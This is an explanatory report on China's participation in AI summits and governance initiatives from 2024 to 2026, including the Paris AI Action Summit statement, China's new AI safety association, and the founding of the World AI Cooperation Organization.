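Reports that China refused to sign an AI agreement in Seoul often refer to a different meeting, the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which South Korea hosted in September 2024. REAIM is a separate series that began in The Hague in 2023. The two Seoul summits are easy to confuse because Britain also co-hosted the REAIM one, along with Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore.

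Officials there adopted a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI, which, like the May texts, has no legal force. It calls for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, and for military AI to comply with national and international law (Fortune, 2024). China attended but did not sign, and its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to reporters' questions. The year before, China had endorsed the more modest "call to action" from The Hague, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

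The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* (2024) suggests that China opted out for strategic reasons, but this is again an outside interpretation. India and Israel also attended without signing, though both had backed the Ministerial Statement in May. The clause on nuclear weapons was probably not Beijing's only objection, because Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that November that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

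## Who represented China in Paris, and what did it sign?

Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing represented China in Paris, and China signed the summit's main statement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced his trip, from 9 to 12 February, in *President Xi Jinping's Special Representative and Vice Premier of the State Council* (2025), published on 7 February, which describes him as a member of the Communist Party's Politburo. Some previews, including one from Africanews and Forrester's *The Artificial Intelligence Action Summit In France*, had wrongly named another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang.

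### How the visit came about

Xi had agreed to Chinese participation nine months earlier, during his state visit to France in May 2024, when the two countries issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. Akin Gump's *France and China Sign Joint Declaration on AI* (2024) dates the declaration to 6 May. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement Between the People's Republic of China and the French Republic* (2025), from President Emmanuel Macron's visit to China in December 2025, dates it to 7 May, perhaps because of the time difference with Beijing.

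The two presidents promised effective measures against the risks of AI and agreed that both its development and its security mattered, according to Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence*. China invited France to its World AI Conference that July and said it was willing to join France's planned summit. When the foreign ministry announced Zhang's trip, its spokesman Lin Jian called it "a concrete step in implementing the consensus reached by the two leaders". Lin also hoped the summit would advance the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations agreement. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* reports the exchange and notes that Wu Zhaohui had not gone to Bletchley Park as Xi's special representative.

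Zhang's responsibilities include industry, information technology and workplace safety. In Geopolitechs' assessment, he sees AI mainly as a tool for industrial development. On a tour of Anhui province in April 2024, he visited a robot maker, a car company and the AI developer iFLYTEK, and called for "the deep integration of AI with manufacturing". That background suited the Paris summit, with its focus on investment and adoption, better than it would have suited Bletchley.

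### Zhang's speech and the meeting with Macron

Zhang spoke on 10 February. According to Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), he described AI as a driving force of a new industrial transformation and presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative as China's contribution to governing it. He asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate more on innovation, spread the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

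Zhang put less emphasis on safety in this speech than Wu had at Bletchley, at least in Xinhua's summary. He spoke of safeguarding security, but the summary includes nothing about testing systems according to their risk or keeping them under human control. He may have said more, since Xinhua reported only a few sentences.

Zhang met Macron the same day, and they talked mostly about relations between China and France. Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative and reaffirmed France's "strategic autonomy", its policy of not simply following its allies. Sending a politician of Zhang's rank was therefore partly a gesture to France.

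On 11 February Zhang joined the leaders' group photograph, whereas Wu had been missing from the one at Bletchley. The delegation otherwise kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, whose author attended several side events.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

Fu Ying, who led a group of Chinese scholars in Paris, spoke more freely. She is a former vice foreign minister and ambassador to London who now works at Tsinghua University. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, put her on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, whose International AI Safety Report had come out shortly before.

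The panel probably took place on 9 February. Fu gives that date in *傅莹:人工智能安全合作应超越地缘政治干扰*, an edited version of her speech. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* also places the discussion before the summit opened on the Monday. Her university's account, however, says 10 February.

Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open-source AI. Fu said that Chinese academics and companies saw its risks but thought openness helped people find and fix weaknesses quickly. She was more worried about large companies whose models are completely opaque. Bengio answered that bad actors could misuse open models, though he accepted that openness made problems easier to spot. This account comes from Fu's own research centre, Tsinghua CISS (*Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, 2025), so it may overstate his concession.

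The argument had more commercial weight than it had at Bletchley, because in January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that could compete with leading American ones. R1's success had shaken financial markets.

The BBC reported that Fu poked fun at Bengio's safety report in front of him. She is more polite in the Tsinghua account, where she says the report attracted much attention in China and calls one passage, on the choices facing governments, "particularly thought-provoking". She criticized the United States most sharply, accusing it of consistently trying to block China's technological progress. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if the two countries cooperated. She thought the machines were more likely to gain the upper hand if the countries used advanced AI against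 each other.

### A Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes

Someone on the panel asked why China had no AI safety institute. Fu replied that China now had an equivalent, a network set up with government support. The network was the China AI Safety and Development Association.

The association launched publicly on 11 February. Its website was already online when DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) appeared on 6 February, and an inaugural event was planned for the 11th. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) confirms that the association debuted at an official side event of the summit. One of Tsinghua's institutes and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. A photograph published with Gong's *AI an Inclusive Tool for Global Development* (2025) shows a side event held by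 Chinese institutions on 11 February.

Zeng Yi had already shown a slide about a similar network in a speech at the United Nations in September 2024. Two months later, the United States hosted the first meeting of a ten-member international network of safety institutes. China was not a member, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had been slow to create a suitable body.

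The new association brought together eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- two bodies connected to the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

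The association's main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues found no sign that it would test models itself, as the British and American institutes do, although three of its members already ran tests. Some of these tests examined whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. The association's leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. Geopolitechs was more sceptical and described the association as a loose network with no secretariat, agenda or obvious resources.

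The association's Chinese name puts development before safety, and the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security. Singer and colleagues think that several of the people involved are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but they attribute the government's backing mainly to its wish to take part in international discussions. The association gave China a representative for meetings of safety institutes but placed no new obligations on Chinese developers.

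### What the Paris statement covers

The full text published by the Prime Minister of Canada sets out six priorities:

1. Make AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides.
2. Ensure that it is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy.
3. Encourage innovation and avoid market concentration.
4. Use AI in ways that are good for jobs and sustainable growth.
5. Make AI sustainable for people and the planet.
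6. Strengthen international cooperation on governance.

The statement contains few concrete measures. It announces a platform for public-interest AI, welcomes an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and supports a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. It also repeats plans already agreed at the United Nations for a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

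A footnote in the French presidency's press version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the statement China signed does not cover its military systems.

China also committed itself to little on the risks of frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of catastrophic harm, but the Paris text does not mention frontier AI, biological weapons or loss of human control. The only risk it promises to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", roughly the reliability of what people read and see.

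The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign such a vague text. CSIS reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Experts still discussed loss of control in Paris, but mostly at side events.

### Why the number of signatories varies

China is on every published list, but the total number of signatories differs between sources. The Canadian version has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025), published in China Daily, gives the same figures. CSIS counted 61 countries and regional blocs, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64.

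The French presidency's press version is part of the explanation. Its 73 numbered entries include international organisations, research institutes, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face, as well as countries. The 58 country entries cover only 57 countries because Estonia appears twice, and Cambodia is missing. The first 64 entries are the 58 country entries and six international bodies, which is probably where HRD's total came from.

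Timing may explain other differences. On 11 February the French presidency said that more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). CSIS's count of 61 does not exactly match either list. The Canadian list is the best guide to which governments signed, since it has no duplicates and includes Cambodia.

### Why the United States and Britain refused

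The two governments had different objections. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry and that American AI must not become a tool of censorship. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states, without naming China. CSIS reported that the US government disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

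China signed the Paris statement, but Britain, which had brought China into the summits, did not. A spokesman for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). On 12 February the Chinese foreign ministry presented the signature as evidence of China's commitment to global AI governance.

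Vance's attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese participants, who had assumed that America and Europe agreed about AI safety. A few hoped China and Europe would cooperate more closely, but most thought the two sides' political differences were too great, according to Geopolitechs.

### What Beijing gained from signing

The statement supports several things China had asked for since 2023. Governments promised to help developing countries build AI capacity, gave the United Nations a large role, and made open models part of their approach, "in compliance with countries frameworks". They also named the 2025 World AI Conference, which China was to host in Shanghai, among the meetings that would follow up on their commitments.

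China did not get everything it wanted. The text does not criticise export controls or exclusive groups of countries. Its long list of existing efforts omits China's Initiative but includes the G7's Hiroshima Process and work by the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. China also accepted references to human rights and gender equality.

These were small concessions for Beijing, because the statement only acknowledges the other initiatives. It was also easier to sign than the Seoul Ministerial Statement, because it contains nothing on sharing test data or setting thresholds for dangerous models.

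### The other Paris initiatives

China welcomed the public-interest AI platform by signing the statement, but the Chinese government was not a founding member. The French presidency lists nine founding countries: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

Chinese companies were more visible. Baidu and Lenovo were founding members of a French-led alliance on sustainable AI, alongside 35 other technology companies. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul safety commitments without a public announcement from the organisers, according to Geopolitechs.

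A separate Paris declaration dealt with human control of AI-enabled weapons. The main statement covers only civil uses, so its list of signatories does not show who supported the weapons declaration.

### China at the New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. China and the United States both endorsed its declaration, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The text is again non-binding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 88 supporters (86 countries and two international organisations) when the declaration came out. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91.

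It is much less clear who represented China in Paris. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes one participant as saying that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent". The article attributes this to the clash with Chinese New Year, which fits better with China's endorsement than a boycott would. The comment does not rule out a small official delegation.

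### Talks with Britain and the United States

China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025. Sun Xiaobo, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office led the talks. The two sides agreed to stay in contact on global governance and to help developing countries, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Concordia AI wrote in *AI Safety in China #21* that frontier safety might have come up, but it could not confirm this because Britain had not published its own account.

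There may have been a second round exactly a year later. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports a meeting on 20 May 2026 with the same two chairs and nearly identical conclusions. Given these similarities, MLex may have misdated the 2025 announcement. But it gives Jones a new job title and correctly calls the day a Wednesday, so a second meeting is plausible but unconfirmed.

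Relations between Britain and China on AI remained uneven. In June 2026 Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, named AI as a field where Britain wanted deeper cooperation with China. By November the Chinese foreign ministry was complaining about a British warning that China would probably use AI often for hacking by 2028. In Global Times' *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026), a spokesperson said such claims would damage trust and called for new cybersecurity rules under the United Nations.

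China also agreed to an intergovernmental AI dialogue with the United States in May 2026. In September, a reporter asked whether this meant a change of policy, and the foreign ministry replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for global governance (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Beijing presented the US dialogue and the UN channel as compatible.

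### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The organization will be based in Shanghai and independent of the United Nations, although its founders pledged to follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

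Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Serbia were among the founding members of the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization. The last four had also signed the Paris statement, so joining it did not mean leaving the wider summit process. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the ceremony, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

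After Paris, some Chinese experts had worried that being excluded from Western safety networks would push China to build a separate governance system with its own standards. The new organisation could become part of such a system, though the founding agreement is not yet evidence of rival safety rules. Fudan University (2026) reported that representatives of at least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed the agreement on 31 July 2026.
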